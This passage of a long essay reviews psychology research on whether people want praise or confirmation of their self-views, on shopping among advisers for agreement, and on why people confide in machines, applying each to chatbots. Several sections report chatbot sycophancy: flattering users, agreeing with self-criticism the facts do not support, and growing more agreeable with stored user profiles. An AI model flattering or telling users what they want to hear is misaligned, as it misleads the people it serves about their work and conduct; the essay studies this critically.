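| What people make of it, such as how accurate it seems | 38 | .18 | .30 | .48 | −.12 |
| Which feedback people seek | 19 | .22 | .25 | .47 | −.03 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | .31 | .08 | .39 | .23 |
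| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | .05 | .19 | .24 | −.14 |

On these figures, people with a low opinion of themselves enjoy praise, tend to doubt it, and seek praise and criticism about equally.

Kwang and Swann conclude that when people seek feedback, self-verification (the wish to be seen as they see themselves) is a stronger motive than self-enhancement (the wish for praise). But the difference is only .03, and their test counts all 1,624 participants as separate measurements, even though the difference varies from study to study. If the 19 studies are the unit instead, the difference is about half its standard error, so neither motive is clearly stronger. By the same check, self-enhancement is still stronger in how feedback feels, by about three standard errors. Self-verification is stronger in what people think of feedback, but that result is less certain, at one and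 a half standard errors.

The way researchers asked about feedback also mattered. Self-verification was stronger when participants chose which feedback to read (.32 against .18), while self-enhancement was stronger when they rated how much they would like to read each kind (.41 against .27). Clicking a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is more like rating than choosing, so a company that relies on such ratings may find more demand for praise than it would by tracking which answers people return to.

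### Two objections

Critics say that self-verification matters little because few people have negative views of themselves. Kwang and Swann accept that roughly 70% of people in an ordinary sample see themselves positively, but argue that when these people seek praise, they may be confirming what they already believe. Dozens of studies cited as evidence of self-enhancement could therefore equally reflect self-verification. For example, supporters of self-enhancement often cite a 1993 article by Constantine Sedikides, but only one of its six studies measured what participants thought of themselves. In that study, the two motives were nearly equal (.50 for self-enhancement and .46 for self-verification).

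This is a good reply, but the same ambiguity means Swann cannot count those studies in his favour. The 70% figure also understates how many people have something unflattering to verify, because the relevant self-view is the one the feedback is about, and a person can be proud of their work and still believe they are a poor friend.

The other objection is that praise feels good to nearly everyone, whatever they think of themselves, and that feelings are the best guide to what people want. Kwang and Swann see no reason to trust feelings over choices. They also suspect that people enjoy praise because it usually comes with something else, such as a pay rise or a new friend. This second reply is weaker, since someone who wants praise for what it brings still wants praise. But if they are right, a chatbot's compliments should feel weaker than the same words from a boss or a friend, because a chatbot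 can't promote anyone or invite them to dinner.

### The cancelled evening, twice

Suppose two people cancel on a friend with an hour's notice, and each asks a chatbot, "Was I wrong?" One thinks of themselves as considerate, the other as someone who lets people down. The chatbot tells both that cancelling was understandable and that worrying about it shows how much they care about their friends.

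Both theories predict that the considerate person will like this answer, because it is pleasant and matches what they believe about themselves. The predictions differ only if the chatbot calls the person the most thoughtful friend anyone could have. According to self-enhancement theory, the person would like that even more, while self-verification theory predicts slight discomfort, like that of people whose spouses admired them too much.

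The other person will probably feel better for a moment and then start to doubt the answer. The chatbot has no record that this is the third cancellation since spring, so they type that in. Chatbots readily accept what users tell them, so the next answer may well confirm a pattern of unreliability. In *The Trouble with Change*, Swann writes that people with negative self-views draw unfavourable judgments out of their partners and see more negativity in others' reactions than is there. With a chatbot, one extra message may be enough to get such a judgment.

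A chatbot that agrees with a user's self-criticism is also being sycophantic if the facts don't support that criticism. A developer who tests only for excessive flattery would miss this. If the chatbot keeps notes about its users, it might repeat the criticism in later conversations. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research by Shomik Jain and colleagues in which a stored user profile increased agreeableness more than other forms of personalisation did. Whether a profile that records low self-esteem makes a chatbot more likely to agree with the user's self-criticism is a separate but important question.

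Some people criticize themselves because they hope to be contradicted. Their first messages could look exactly like those of self-verifiers with a low opinion of themselves, who want it confirmed. The difference should appear once the chatbot disagrees. People who wanted reassurance have it and can stop, whereas self-verifiers would be more likely to offer further evidence of their faults, such as a birthday they forgot last year.

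Swann's theory doesn't settle whether people talking to a chatbot will prefer praise or confirmation of how they see themselves. A chatbot won't reject them, so they should be freer to seek an unflattering view. But many people will ask late in the evening when they are tired, and Hixon and Swann's account suggests that tired people settle for praise. The person who lets friends down might accept the comfort that night but no longer believe it the next morning.

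### Tests with AI

In *Personal Validation Effect in LLMs* (Pataranutaporn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 238 people spent ten rounds investing $10,000 of play money. They then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. In fact, the researchers had written the predictions beforehand and assigned them at random. Half the participants read favourable predictions that they would invest rationally and earn more, and half read unfavourable ones that they would invest impulsively and earn less.

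People who received a favorable prediction from the AI rated it 36% more valid (5.20 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale), 42% more personal, 27% more reliable and 22% more useful than people who received an unfavorable one. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a longer account of the same experiment, reports no significant difference in this effect between the AI, astrology and personality predictions. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition*, which used the same participants, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) found that people who believed the astrology predictions also tended to believe the AI's.

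The result looks like self-enhancement, but the researchers didn't ask participants beforehand what kind of investors they thought they were. Suppose 70% thought they were good investors, and everyone gave a 6 to a verdict that matched their self-view and a 3 to one that didn't. The favourable verdict would then average 5.1 and the unfavourable one 3.9. The actual validity ratings averaged 4.89 and 3.70 across all three sources, which is nearly the same gap. So self-verification alone could produce the difference between the averages.

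It probably isn't the whole explanation. In that imaginary case, people would split into two camps, so ratings of the favourable verdict would have a standard deviation of at least 1.37. The actual figure was 1.32, even though real ratings also vary for other reasons. A simple liking for good news probably also plays a part, assuming the 70% figure holds for investing.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested flattery and agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two chatbots praised the user ("That's an excellent point!") and two kept a neutral, professional tone. Within each pair, one chatbot argued for the user's view while the other kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed from 1 to 7.

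| Tone | Agreed with the user | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found a chatbot that agreed with them more authentic than a balanced one when it didn't compliment them, but less authentic when it did. Sun and Wang link the loss of authenticity to lower trust. Still, praise made a chatbot feel more like a social presence, and agreement made participants less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws.

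The pattern is plausible but not yet well established. The interaction between tone and agreement is statistically significant (p = .033) but explains only about 2% of the variation, and neither gap in the table is large relative to its margin of error. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

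*When Flattery Backfires* (2026) found similarly mixed reactions among 167 people who got product recommendations from a company's AI agent. More flattery made the agent seem both warmer and less sincere.

This complicates the prediction that people with low self-views will enjoy praise but doubt it because it clashes with what they believe about themselves. Sun and Wang's participants were not chosen for low self-esteem, and they still doubted a chatbot that both praised and agreed with them. Most probably just suspected that it was trying to please. When the person who lets friends down thinks "it's only saying that", they may be reacting as anyone would.

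Finding out that praise was empty can also hurt. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who lost motivation and questioned their work when they realised their confidence rested on flattery. Their disappointment fits self-assessment, because they had taken the praise as information about how good their work was. It also fits self-enhancement, because a compliment gives little pleasure once its recipient stops believing it.

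### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test self-verification with a chatbot directly. Researchers would first need to measure how considerate participants think they are and how sure they are of it, then ask them to describe a time they let someone down. The chatbot would then give a verdict chosen at random to be kinder or harsher than the participant's own, with the same tone in both cases. Participants would rate how the verdict felt and how accurate it seemed, then choose whether to continue with a chatbot that had judged them kindly or one that had judged them harshly. If Swann is right, people who are sure they are inconsiderate should feel better after the kind verdict but choose the harsh chatbot more often than people who are confident they are considerate.

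Interviews come closest so far to answering this question. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions said the conversations confirmed that their thoughts and feelings were legitimate. One found that explaining their views on identity and ethics to the AI sharpened those views. Another had become more confident, but couldn't tell whether this came from working through psychological problems or from the "raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". This is partly what Swann would expect, but growing confidence also changes a person's self-view, and self-verification should work against that change.

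UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* reports an experiment in which people talked to two versions of GPT-4, one prompted to speak like someone with anxiety and one like someone without it. The more anxious a participant was, the more they liked the anxious version. They could simply have liked a chatbot that resembled them. Self-verification is about being seen as you see yourself, and a chatbot can sound anxious without treating the user as anxious.

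Swann's theory also assumes that people's self-views are settled before the conversation starts. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, found that people's views of their own personality moved towards the traits the chatbot displayed. In experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, flattering chatbots raised people's opinion of themselves. Swann would expect firmly held views to resist this better than vague ones. But if the effect lasts and builds up, someone who at first doubts a chatbot's praise could come to believe it, and both theories would then predict that they want the praise.

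## How do people choose which friend to ask?

After the cancelled evening, the person could ask another friend instead of a chatbot. They probably know which friend would say "of course you cancelled, you were exhausted" and which would say "again?" Advice-shopping means choosing advisers, or asking one after another, to get the answer one hopes for. Doing this with friends takes effort and has social drawbacks, which limits how much people do it.

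Expected agreement is only one influence on whom people ask. In a survey published in 2013, the sociologist Mario Small found that nearly half the people with whom Americans discussed important matters were not people they considered personally important. Often they knew about the subject or happened to be around. Jaquiery and Yeung's *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reviews earlier studies which found that experts' advice influences people more than novices' advice does. And because people tend to befriend others like themselves, someone who asks whoever is nearest will often hear a like-minded view without having looked for one. To find out whether people choose advisers for their agreement, researchers therefore have to use advisers who are not the participants' friends and who differ in little besides how much they agree with the participant.

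### Agreement as a sign of competence

Jaquiery and Yeung studied how people choose between advisers in nine experiments with 360 people. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, or when a historical event happened. They then saw a computerised adviser's answer and could change their own. After practising with two advisers, they chose which one to consult on each new question.

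In one version of the dots task, both advisers were right 71% of the time, but one agreed with the participant's first answer in 77% of cases and the other in 52%. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct, and they chose the more agreeable adviser 61% of the time. In the history task, they chose the more agreeable adviser 63% of the time without feedback and 52% with it, though that difference could be chance. Feedback had a much clearer effect when participants had to choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. Those who learned the correct answers picked the accurate adviser 83% of the time, while those who didn't were split about evenly, with some always choosing the accurate adviser and others always choosing the agreeable one.

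It can be sensible for people to choose an adviser who often agrees with them, because agreement is a rough sign of quality when they can't check the answers. Someone who is right 71% of the time on questions with two possible answers will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time in 63% of cases, when both are right (0.71 × 0.80) or both are wrong (0.29 × 0.20). With an adviser who is right 60% of the time, they will agree in 54% of cases.

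Agreement is a sign of a good adviser only if the person asking is right more than half the time and the adviser judges independently. If the person is right 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with them less often (44%) than one who is right 60% of the time (48%). A friend who says what people want to hear will agree with everyone, however little that friend knows. People rarely get clear feedback on questions like "Was I wrong to cancel?", so they can easily mistake a pleasing adviser for a wise one.

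*'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023) tested how people choose an adviser on a subject they know little about. The researchers asked 600 people in England and Wales ten economics questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them the answers of two computerised advisers. The "Expert" always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The "Populist" gave the answer that most people had chosen in a pilot study, which was right four times out of ten. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then chose one to answer the questions for them, and earned £3.15 if they chose the Expert and £1.05 if they chose the Populist.

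Of the 200 participants who got no further information, only 32.5% chose the Expert, less than the 50% expected by chance. Excluding ties, 85% chose the adviser who agreed with more of their answers. This was mostly reasonable given how sure they were of those answers. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rational person with the same confidence would have chosen the Expert even less often (28.5%). The participants' main mistake was being too confident about economics.

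Another 200 of the 600 also learned how many questions they had got right, which was enough to identify the Expert. The Expert is always correct, so if someone got four questions right, the Expert must be the adviser who shares exactly four of their answers. Even so, only 42% of them chose the Expert. The remaining 200 saw a stranger's answers and score instead of their own, so their own pride wasn't involved, and 34% of them chose the Expert. People seem to treat agreement as evidence of competence even when the opinions aren't theirs.

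### When a like-minded friend is the better choice

The friend who tends to side with you is sometimes the better one to ask. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that you were right to cancel. If you ask nobody, your best guess is that you were right, which will be correct 70% of the time. A loyal friend says "you were right" every time you were, and half the time when you weren't. A stern friend has the opposite bias and says "you were wrong" every time you were, and half the time when you weren't.

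The loyal friend criticises you only when you deserve it, so you can trust the criticism. This friend catches half of the 30% of cases in which you were wrong, which raises your accuracy from 70% to 85%. The stern friend's criticism leaves your accuracy at 70%. In 100 such situations, the stern friend would criticise you 30 times when you were wrong and 35 times when you were right, so even after being criticised you should still think you were probably right.

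The stern friend becomes the better one to ask if friends never say anything false but sometimes keep quiet. Suppose the loyal friend speaks up in 80% of the cases where you were right and 60% of those where you were wrong, while the stern friend speaks up in 60% and 80%. You already assume that you were right, so a friend can improve your accuracy only by telling you when you were wrong. You would judge correctly 88% of the time after asking the loyal friend and 94% of the time after asking the stern one.

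Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, tested whether people can tell these situations apart. Their 344 participants guessed whether a ball was green or orange, knowing which colour was more likely, and earned $10 if their guess was correct in a randomly drawn round. Before each guess, they chose between two computerised sources whose biases they could see. They picked the better source 64% of the time when the sources could give false reports, but only 52% of the time when the sources could give no report. They chose correctly 89% of the time when one source was plainly better, so they understood the task.

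Most participants followed a recognisable rule. Charness and colleagues estimate that 37% of these chose the better source in both situations, 34% always chose the source that leaned towards the colour they already thought more likely, and 17% always chose the source that leaned the other way. People who picked the better source improved their guesses about seven times as much as those who picked the worse one. Participants had no emotional stake in the colour of a ball, and many explained in writing why they thought their mistaken rule was a good one. So people can prefer like-minded advisers without being vain, although vanity may well add to the preference. This preference probably does most harm among tactful friends, who tend to keep criticism to themselves rather than lie.

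### What it costs to ask

A person who asks a friend for advice may worry about looking incompetent. *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer, 2015) found that this worry is common and mostly mistaken. *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, describes an experiment in which 199 students could message a partner before attempting a brain teaser. Of the students paid for correct answers, 73.5% asked the partner for advice, compared with 32.7% of those whose pay depended on how competent the partner thought they were.

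In another experiment, 170 students finished a brain teaser and then got a message from a simulated partner who was about to attempt it. Half the messages ended with "Do you have any advice?" Students who received these rated the partner as more competent, apparently because they felt flattered and thought asking them was smart. But people thought less of someone who asked them about a subject they knew they were bad at, and asking about a very easy task made no difference to how competent the asker seemed.

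This work calls for some caution because Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In late 2023, many of her collaborators had used a website called Many Co-Authors to report who collected the data for their joint papers. The site does not check their answers. Her collaborators on the 2015 paper say that Gino collected the data for one of its eight studies and that they don't know about the other seven. That isn't evidence of a problem with the paper, but an independent replication would be more valuable than usual.

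The experiments are also about skill, but someone who asks "was I wrong?" is more likely to fear looking selfish than stupid. A friend may admire them for asking and still think worse of them for what they did. Rowsey (2022) argues in *Seeking Advice in the Workplace* that a bystander, whom the request doesn't flatter, may take it as a sign of low ability and give the asker less credit. With private matters, the equivalent risk is gossip, since the friend who hears about the cancelled evening may well know the friend who spent it alone, and the asker can't take the story back.

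Asking for help can also make people feel indebted, but they seem to overestimate how unwelcome their requests are. Scientific American describes experiments by Frank Flynn and Vanessa Bohns in which participants asked strangers on a campus for small favours, such as the use of a phone. Participants overestimated by 50% how many people they would have to ask. Friends may also find it rewarding to give advice, since *Advice Giving* (Schaerer, Tost and colleagues, 2018) found in four studies that doing so makes people feel more powerful.

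People tend to underestimate the offence they cause by ignoring advice. In *Seeker Beware*, an early report of their research, Blunden, Gino and colleagues (2016) had 316 people imagine spending hours on career advice for a junior colleague. They rated their willingness to advise him again at 5.96 out of 7 if he followed the advice and 3.70 if he didn't. Other participants imagined being the junior colleague, and they underestimated how badly the adviser would react.

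People may react more strongly to imagined colleagues than to real ones. When another 203 people recalled a real occasion, the gap was smaller (6.18 against 4.66), and it fell by about half once the researchers accounted for how well things had turned out and a few other features of the situation. Advisers who felt closer to the person were more willing to advise them again, so friendship may reduce the reluctance. Little else did, and advisers stayed just as reluctant after imagining the other person's point of view or remembering advice they had ignored themselves.

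The published version, *Seeker beware* (Blunden, Logg and colleagues, 2019), adds that experts take the most offence, and that advisers also penalise people for consulting others. Fernando Fischmann's *How Asking Multiple People for Advice Can Backfire* (2019) reprints the researchers' own summary, which describes an experiment with 186 experienced workers on an online job platform. All of them believed that a newcomer had asked them for advice, and half also believed that the newcomer had asked four other experts. That half expected the newcomer to ignore their advice, thought the newcomer less competent, and more often chose a different partner for the next task. According to Many Co-Authors, Gino collected none of the data for *Seeker beware*.

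Blunden and colleagues trace the offence to a misunderstanding. People who ask for advice mostly want more options, while advisers think their job is to narrow the options down. Many people take the risk anyway. Of 119 American employees who had sought advice in the past month, 58% had consulted several people and 53% had ignored some of the advice they received. Each additional friend is one more person to offend, and because friends talk to each other, a fourth friend asked about the same cancelled evening may already know that three others were asked.

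### What a "yes" is worth

Besides its social drawbacks, shopping for advice makes the answer less informative. How much less depends on how often a friend says yes to people who were in the wrong. Suppose a candid friend says "you were right" 60% of the time when you were and 20% of the time when you weren't. A yes is then three times as likely if you were right (0.6 / 0.2), so it multiplies your odds of having been right by 3. If you started at even odds (50%), a yes brings you to 3 to 1 (75%).

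Suppose you ask up to three such friends, who judge independently, and stop at the first yes. If you were right, the chance that all three say no is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the chance of getting a yes is 0.936. If you were wrong, the chance that all three say no is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance of getting a yes is 0.488. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that you were right by only 0.936 / 0.488, or about 1.9. Asking up to three friends instead of one raises the chance of hearing "you were right" when you were wrong from 20% to 49%.

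The figure of 1.9 applies to somebody who knows you were willing to ask up to three friends but not how many you asked, such as a partner to whom you say "my friend thinks I was right." You know more, because you heard the noes. Each no halves the odds that you were right (0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5), so one no followed by a yes multiplies your original odds by 1.5. Two noes followed by a yes multiply them by 0.75, so you should be less sure that you were right than before you asked anyone.

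| What you heard | Odds multiplied by | Chance you were right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes from the only candid friend you asked | 3 | 75% |
| Yes from the second friend, after one no | 1.5 | 60% |
| Yes from the third friend, after two noes | 0.75 | 43% |
| Yes from one of up to three friends, number unknown | 1.9 | 66% |
| Yes from one of up to ten friends, number unknown | 1.12 | 53% |
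| Yes from one friend who nearly always says yes | 1.125 | 53% |

The last row shows a friend who says yes 90% of the time when you were right and 80% of the time when you weren't, so a yes multiplies the odds that you were right by only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Someone willing to ask up to ten candid friends until one says yes learns about as little from that yes as from this flatterer's.

Asking several friends does no harm if you count every answer, even if you planned to stop at the first yes, because three opinions are better than one. The harm comes from forgetting some of the answers. If you hear no, no, yes and a month later remember only that a friend took your side, you will think there is a 75% chance you were right, when the chance based on all three answers is 43%.

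People can make this mistake even if they remember the noes, because they can explain them away ("she's always hard on me"). Yaniv and Milyavsky gave participants two, four or eight opinions on questions they had already answered. Participants gave much less weight to the opinions furthest from their own, so they gained less from the advice than they could have. Someone who consults a balanced group of friends can therefore end up with much the same result as someone who asks only the loyal ones.

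The calculation also assumes that the friends judge independently, but they all hear the story from the same person. If that person leaves out the two earlier cancellations each time, a third friend's agreement adds little evidence beyond the first friend's.

### Companies that shop for auditors

Companies face a similar temptation with their auditors, the accountants who check a company's financial statements and state whether they are fair. A company chooses and pays its auditor, and an unfavourable opinion can frighten lenders and investors. A company that expects an unfavourable opinion can look for a more accommodating firm, a practice accountants call opinion shopping.

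Early evidence suggested that companies tried this without much success. In 1982 Chee Chow and Steven Rice found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after an unfavourable opinion, but that those who changed were no more likely than others to get a clean one the next year. However, companies that change auditors are often in worse shape, so they might have done worse still by staying. Clive Lennox addressed this problem in a 2000 study of British companies by estimating which opinion each company would have received had it made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. He concluded that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often, and therefore that opinion shopping works. His conclusion depends on statistical estimates of opinions that no auditor gave, and a company can also have honest reasons to leave an auditor, such as the fee.

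Changing auditors is also slow, expensive and public. Companies listed in the United States have to announce the change, report recent disagreements with the old auditor, and disclose whether they consulted the new one beforehand about the opinion it might give. Investors can then give less weight to a clean opinion that the company had to search for. People don't have to disclose which friends they asked, so a partner who hears "my friend thinks I was right" doesn't know how many others were asked first.

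### Asking a chatbot again

A chatbot removes most of the obstacles that discourage people from asking one friend after another until they get the answer they want. The user doesn't have to find someone who is awake and willing to listen, and doesn't owe anyone a favour afterwards. A chatbot won't tell a mutual friend what the user said, although the company behind it may keep the conversation. It also won't take offence if the user ignores its advice or asks elsewhere. Many people also expect it to judge them less, which may be a reason they choose it.

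Without these drawbacks, a chatbot user who dislikes an answer can look for another in seconds. Chatbot responses are partly random, so regenerating one can turn a no into a yes. This is more like asking the same friend on a different day than asking a second friend, because every response comes from the same model with the same leanings. Switching to another company's model is closer to asking someone new, but developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models probably share many mistakes.

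Rephrasing the question may distort the answer most. An old friend remembers the other two cancellations even if the person doesn't mention them, whereas a chatbot usually has only what the user has typed or what it has stored from earlier chats. Suppose a chatbot is as candid as the friend in the example, but leaving out the earlier cancellations raises its chance of saying yes to someone who was wrong from 20% to 50%. A yes then multiplies the odds that the user was right by 1.2 instead of 3. The user may not see this as shopping for an answer, since each new version of the story can seem like a clarification.

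Because chatbots are easy to consult, they also make it easier to look for criticism. A user can ask one to make the annoyed friend's case, or tell the story from the friend's side in a new conversation, without seeming disloyal to anyone. The experiments with feedback suggest that people would use a chatbot this way more often if they regularly found out how its advice had turned out.

Many users won't need to shop around for approval, because chatbots affirm people more often than other people do and the first answer will already be a yes. A no is rare but still informative. The flatterer in the table says no 10% of the time when you were right and 20% of the time when you weren't, so its no halves the odds that you were right, just as a candid friend's no does. A user who regenerates the response after a no discards the most useful answer an agreeable chatbot is likely to give.

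## Do people confide in machines because machines judge less?

People who fear being judged might take a private matter to a machine even if they aren't looking for agreement. Research on this began decades before chatbots could hold a conversation, and the older results mostly support the idea. The results for chatbots are more mixed, partly because studies compare them with different kinds of people.

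### Questionnaires, virtual interviewers and robots

*Self disclosure on computer forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 studies from 1969 to 1994 that compared computer questionnaires with paper forms or human interviewers. People revealed more about themselves to the computer. The difference was larger when the alternative was a face-to-face interview, when the questions were sensitive, and when the respondents were medical or psychiatric patients. One would expect this if people worried about what an interviewer would think of them. The difference was smaller in later studies but hadn't disappeared.

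Weisband and Kiesler thought that computers made people feel safe from criticism and gave them an illusion of privacy. But a computer form also removes the interviewer from the room, which could matter even if the interviewer never sees the answers. In the 2014 conference paper *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of believing that somebody is listening. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a spoken health interview with SimSensei, an animated on-screen interviewer that asked about topics such as sleep, nodded, and expressed sympathy.

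The experimenters told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer. They told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was controlling the interviewer. In both groups, a human operator chose the interviewer's responses in some sessions and software chose them in the rest. Every participant was alone in the room.

People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear that the interviewer would think badly of them than people who believed a person was in control (16.5 against 18.6 on the questionnaire). They also scored lower on a test of how hard people try to look good. Whether a person or a computer actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either result. One participant who believed someone was watching complained afterwards that they would otherwise have said "a lot more stuff".

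The effect on fear is probably smaller than the d = 0.75 the paper reports, because its own averages and standard errors imply about 0.4, close to the 0.37 it gives for trying to look good. Gratch and colleagues also analysed only 154 of the 239 participants. They appear to have dropped more than 50 people for not believing what the experimenters told them, and people who accept one story may differ from people who accept the other. The questionnaires measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. A later journal article by the same team partly addresses this. According to USC Today, it found that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

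A talking face might itself make people self-conscious. Gratch and colleagues mention a study by Vardoulakis in which patients tried harder to look good the longer they used a virtual human, while patients who used a text system tried less hard over time. If the text result holds for today's chatbots, which people mostly type to, regular users should become more candid over time.

People also seem to prefer machines in embarrassing situations. In five studies, Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022, *Robots do not judge*) found that customers felt less judged by a robot than by a human employee when they collected medication for a sexually transmitted disease or were confronted with their own mistake. They preferred the robot in these situations, although customers are often reluctant to deal with one. *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters* attributes the lower embarrassment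 customers expected with a robot to their belief that it had less agency than an employee, meaning less capacity to act on intentions and form opinions. Their beliefs about whether the robot had emotions did not help explain the result.

This may not fully apply to chatbots. A pharmacy robot hands over a packet, but a chatbot can discuss whether someone treated their friend badly. The more a chatbot seems to have its own views, the more reason users have to wonder what it thinks of them.

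### Who chooses the AI

Shi and colleagues recruited 1,951 participants for three studies of whether people would rather confide in an AI or a human stranger. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad. They rated what they would expect from telling each listener about it and chose which they would prefer to talk to. The AI was the choice of 75.5% in the first study, 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third.

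People who chose the AI and people who chose the human had very different expectations. The table shows the average gap between each group's ratings of the two listeners on a seven-point scale.

| Expectation | 1,279 people who chose the AI | 615 people who chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from judgment | AI better by 1.93 | No clear difference (0.06) |
| Emotional support | Human better by 0.10 | Human better by 2.24 |
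| Confidentiality | AI better by 1.04 | Human better by 0.97 |
| Quality of advice | AI better by 0.63 | Human better by 1.26 |

People who chose the AI over a human stranger expected very slightly more emotional support from the stranger, but they thought the AI would judge them far less (d = 1.17). People who chose the stranger expected about the same amount of judgment from both and much more support from the stranger. Fear of judgment therefore seems common but far from universal, and people who don't have it see little reason to prefer a machine.

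Shi and colleagues then used all four expectations together to predict the choices. A one-unit increase in the human's lead on emotional support multiplied the odds of choosing the human by 3.25, compared with 2.25 for non-judgment. For someone otherwise undecided, these increases would raise the chance of choosing the human from 50% to 76% and 69%, respectively. Advice and confidentiality were weaker predictors, with odds ratios of 1.40 and 1.36.

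These odds ratios show that expectations and choices go together, but not that the expectations caused the choices, because nobody assigned the expectations at random. In the first study, people chose a listener before they rated the two, so they could have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice. Shi and colleagues reversed the order in the other studies and found the same pattern. But someone who regularly confides in ChatGPT will already prefer it and may rate it generously on everything.

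Each group thought its preferred listener would be about a point better at keeping a secret. They can't both be right, which suggests some favouritism. But favouritism doesn't explain the whole table, because people who chose the AI didn't expect more emotional support from it, and people who chose the human didn't expect less judgment from the human.

Gratch and colleagues assigned beliefs at random, but their participants couldn't choose an interviewer. Researchers could combine the two designs by letting participants choose a listener and telling a random half that the human would later rate their character. If that half chose the AI more often than the other half, it would show that expecting judgment changes the choice.

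### When people get the other listener

In the second and third studies, participants then discussed their experience by text for five minutes. Their partner was either an AI (OpenAI's GPT-4o in one study and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) or another participant who acted as the listener. The researchers assigned partners at random, regardless of what people had chosen, and told each person whether their partner was an AI or a person. Human and AI listeners got the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience.

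The AI clearly outdid the human listeners only among people who had chosen it. Those who wanted an AI and got one rated their satisfaction 1.22 points higher and their enjoyment 1.09 points higher than those who wanted an AI but got a human. People who wanted a human but got an AI found the conversation about as empathetic and enjoyable as people who talked to a human did, and were somewhat more satisfied. Among people who talked to a human, having asked for one made no significant difference.

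The AI's messages scored as equally empathetic on an automated rating whether or not the person had chosen an AI, so people who had chosen one seem to have received similar messages more warmly. The human listeners were also a weak comparison, since they were untrained and wrote about 15 words per message to the AI's 57.

Human listeners turned out to be much less judgmental than people had feared. After talking to a stranger for five minutes, participants rated human listeners 1.23 points higher for non-judgment than they had beforehand (d = 1.02). Ratings of the AI rose by 0.52 points, so its apparent lead fell by more than half, from about 1.3 points to an estimated 0.6.

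People expected more emotional support from a human than from an AI, but those who chose a human and got one felt 0.69 points less supported than they had expected.

Participants then said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, as did 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But the numbers in each condition suggest that preferences shifted more towards humans than towards AI.

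Among people who went on to talk to an AI, 67.7% had chosen the AI beforehand, so that share rose by only about 2 percentage points after the conversation. Among those who went on to talk to a human, it fell about 17 points, from 62.2% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the wording changed slightly, from "another participant" to "a human stranger". Still, the fall is what one would expect if fear of judgment had kept some people away from human listeners and a harmless conversation had reassured them.

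### Evidence that people prefer a human

In four studies with 691 people, reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants picked a human over an AI in 57.1% to 62.1% of their choices, depending on the study. In three of the studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had just died. They then chose between decks of cards labeled "HUMAN" and "AI" and read a message from the source they had picked. In the other study, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received real replies to one or two.

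Participants preferred humans but rated the AI's messages as more empathetic and said the messages made them feel more heard. The gap was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when students wrote the human messages, but only about 0.2 when the writers were crisis responders and others selected for their highly empathetic writing. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the same pattern in the wider literature, where people rate AI's words highly but still prefer human empathy.

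People value the same words more if they think a human wrote them. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes nine experiments in which over 6,000 participants rated identical messages as more supportive when they were labeled as human. Some were willing to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI's immediately. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard adds that the label mattered for messages that expressed care or shared the person's feelings, but made almost no difference for those that mainly showed understanding of the person's situation. This fits what participants expected in Shi and colleagues' studies, where those who chose a human did so for emotional support.

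Some experiments also find that people disclose more to a partner who seems human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes one in which Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too.

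This is weak evidence against the idea that people confide in machines because they fear judgment. The sample was tiny, and the questions covered subjects such as work and personal goals, which gave people little to be ashamed of. Longer answers aren't necessarily more honest, and the answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions. Shi and colleagues' participants also wrote more to the AI than to the human (29 words per message against 21), perhaps because the AI's messages were longer.

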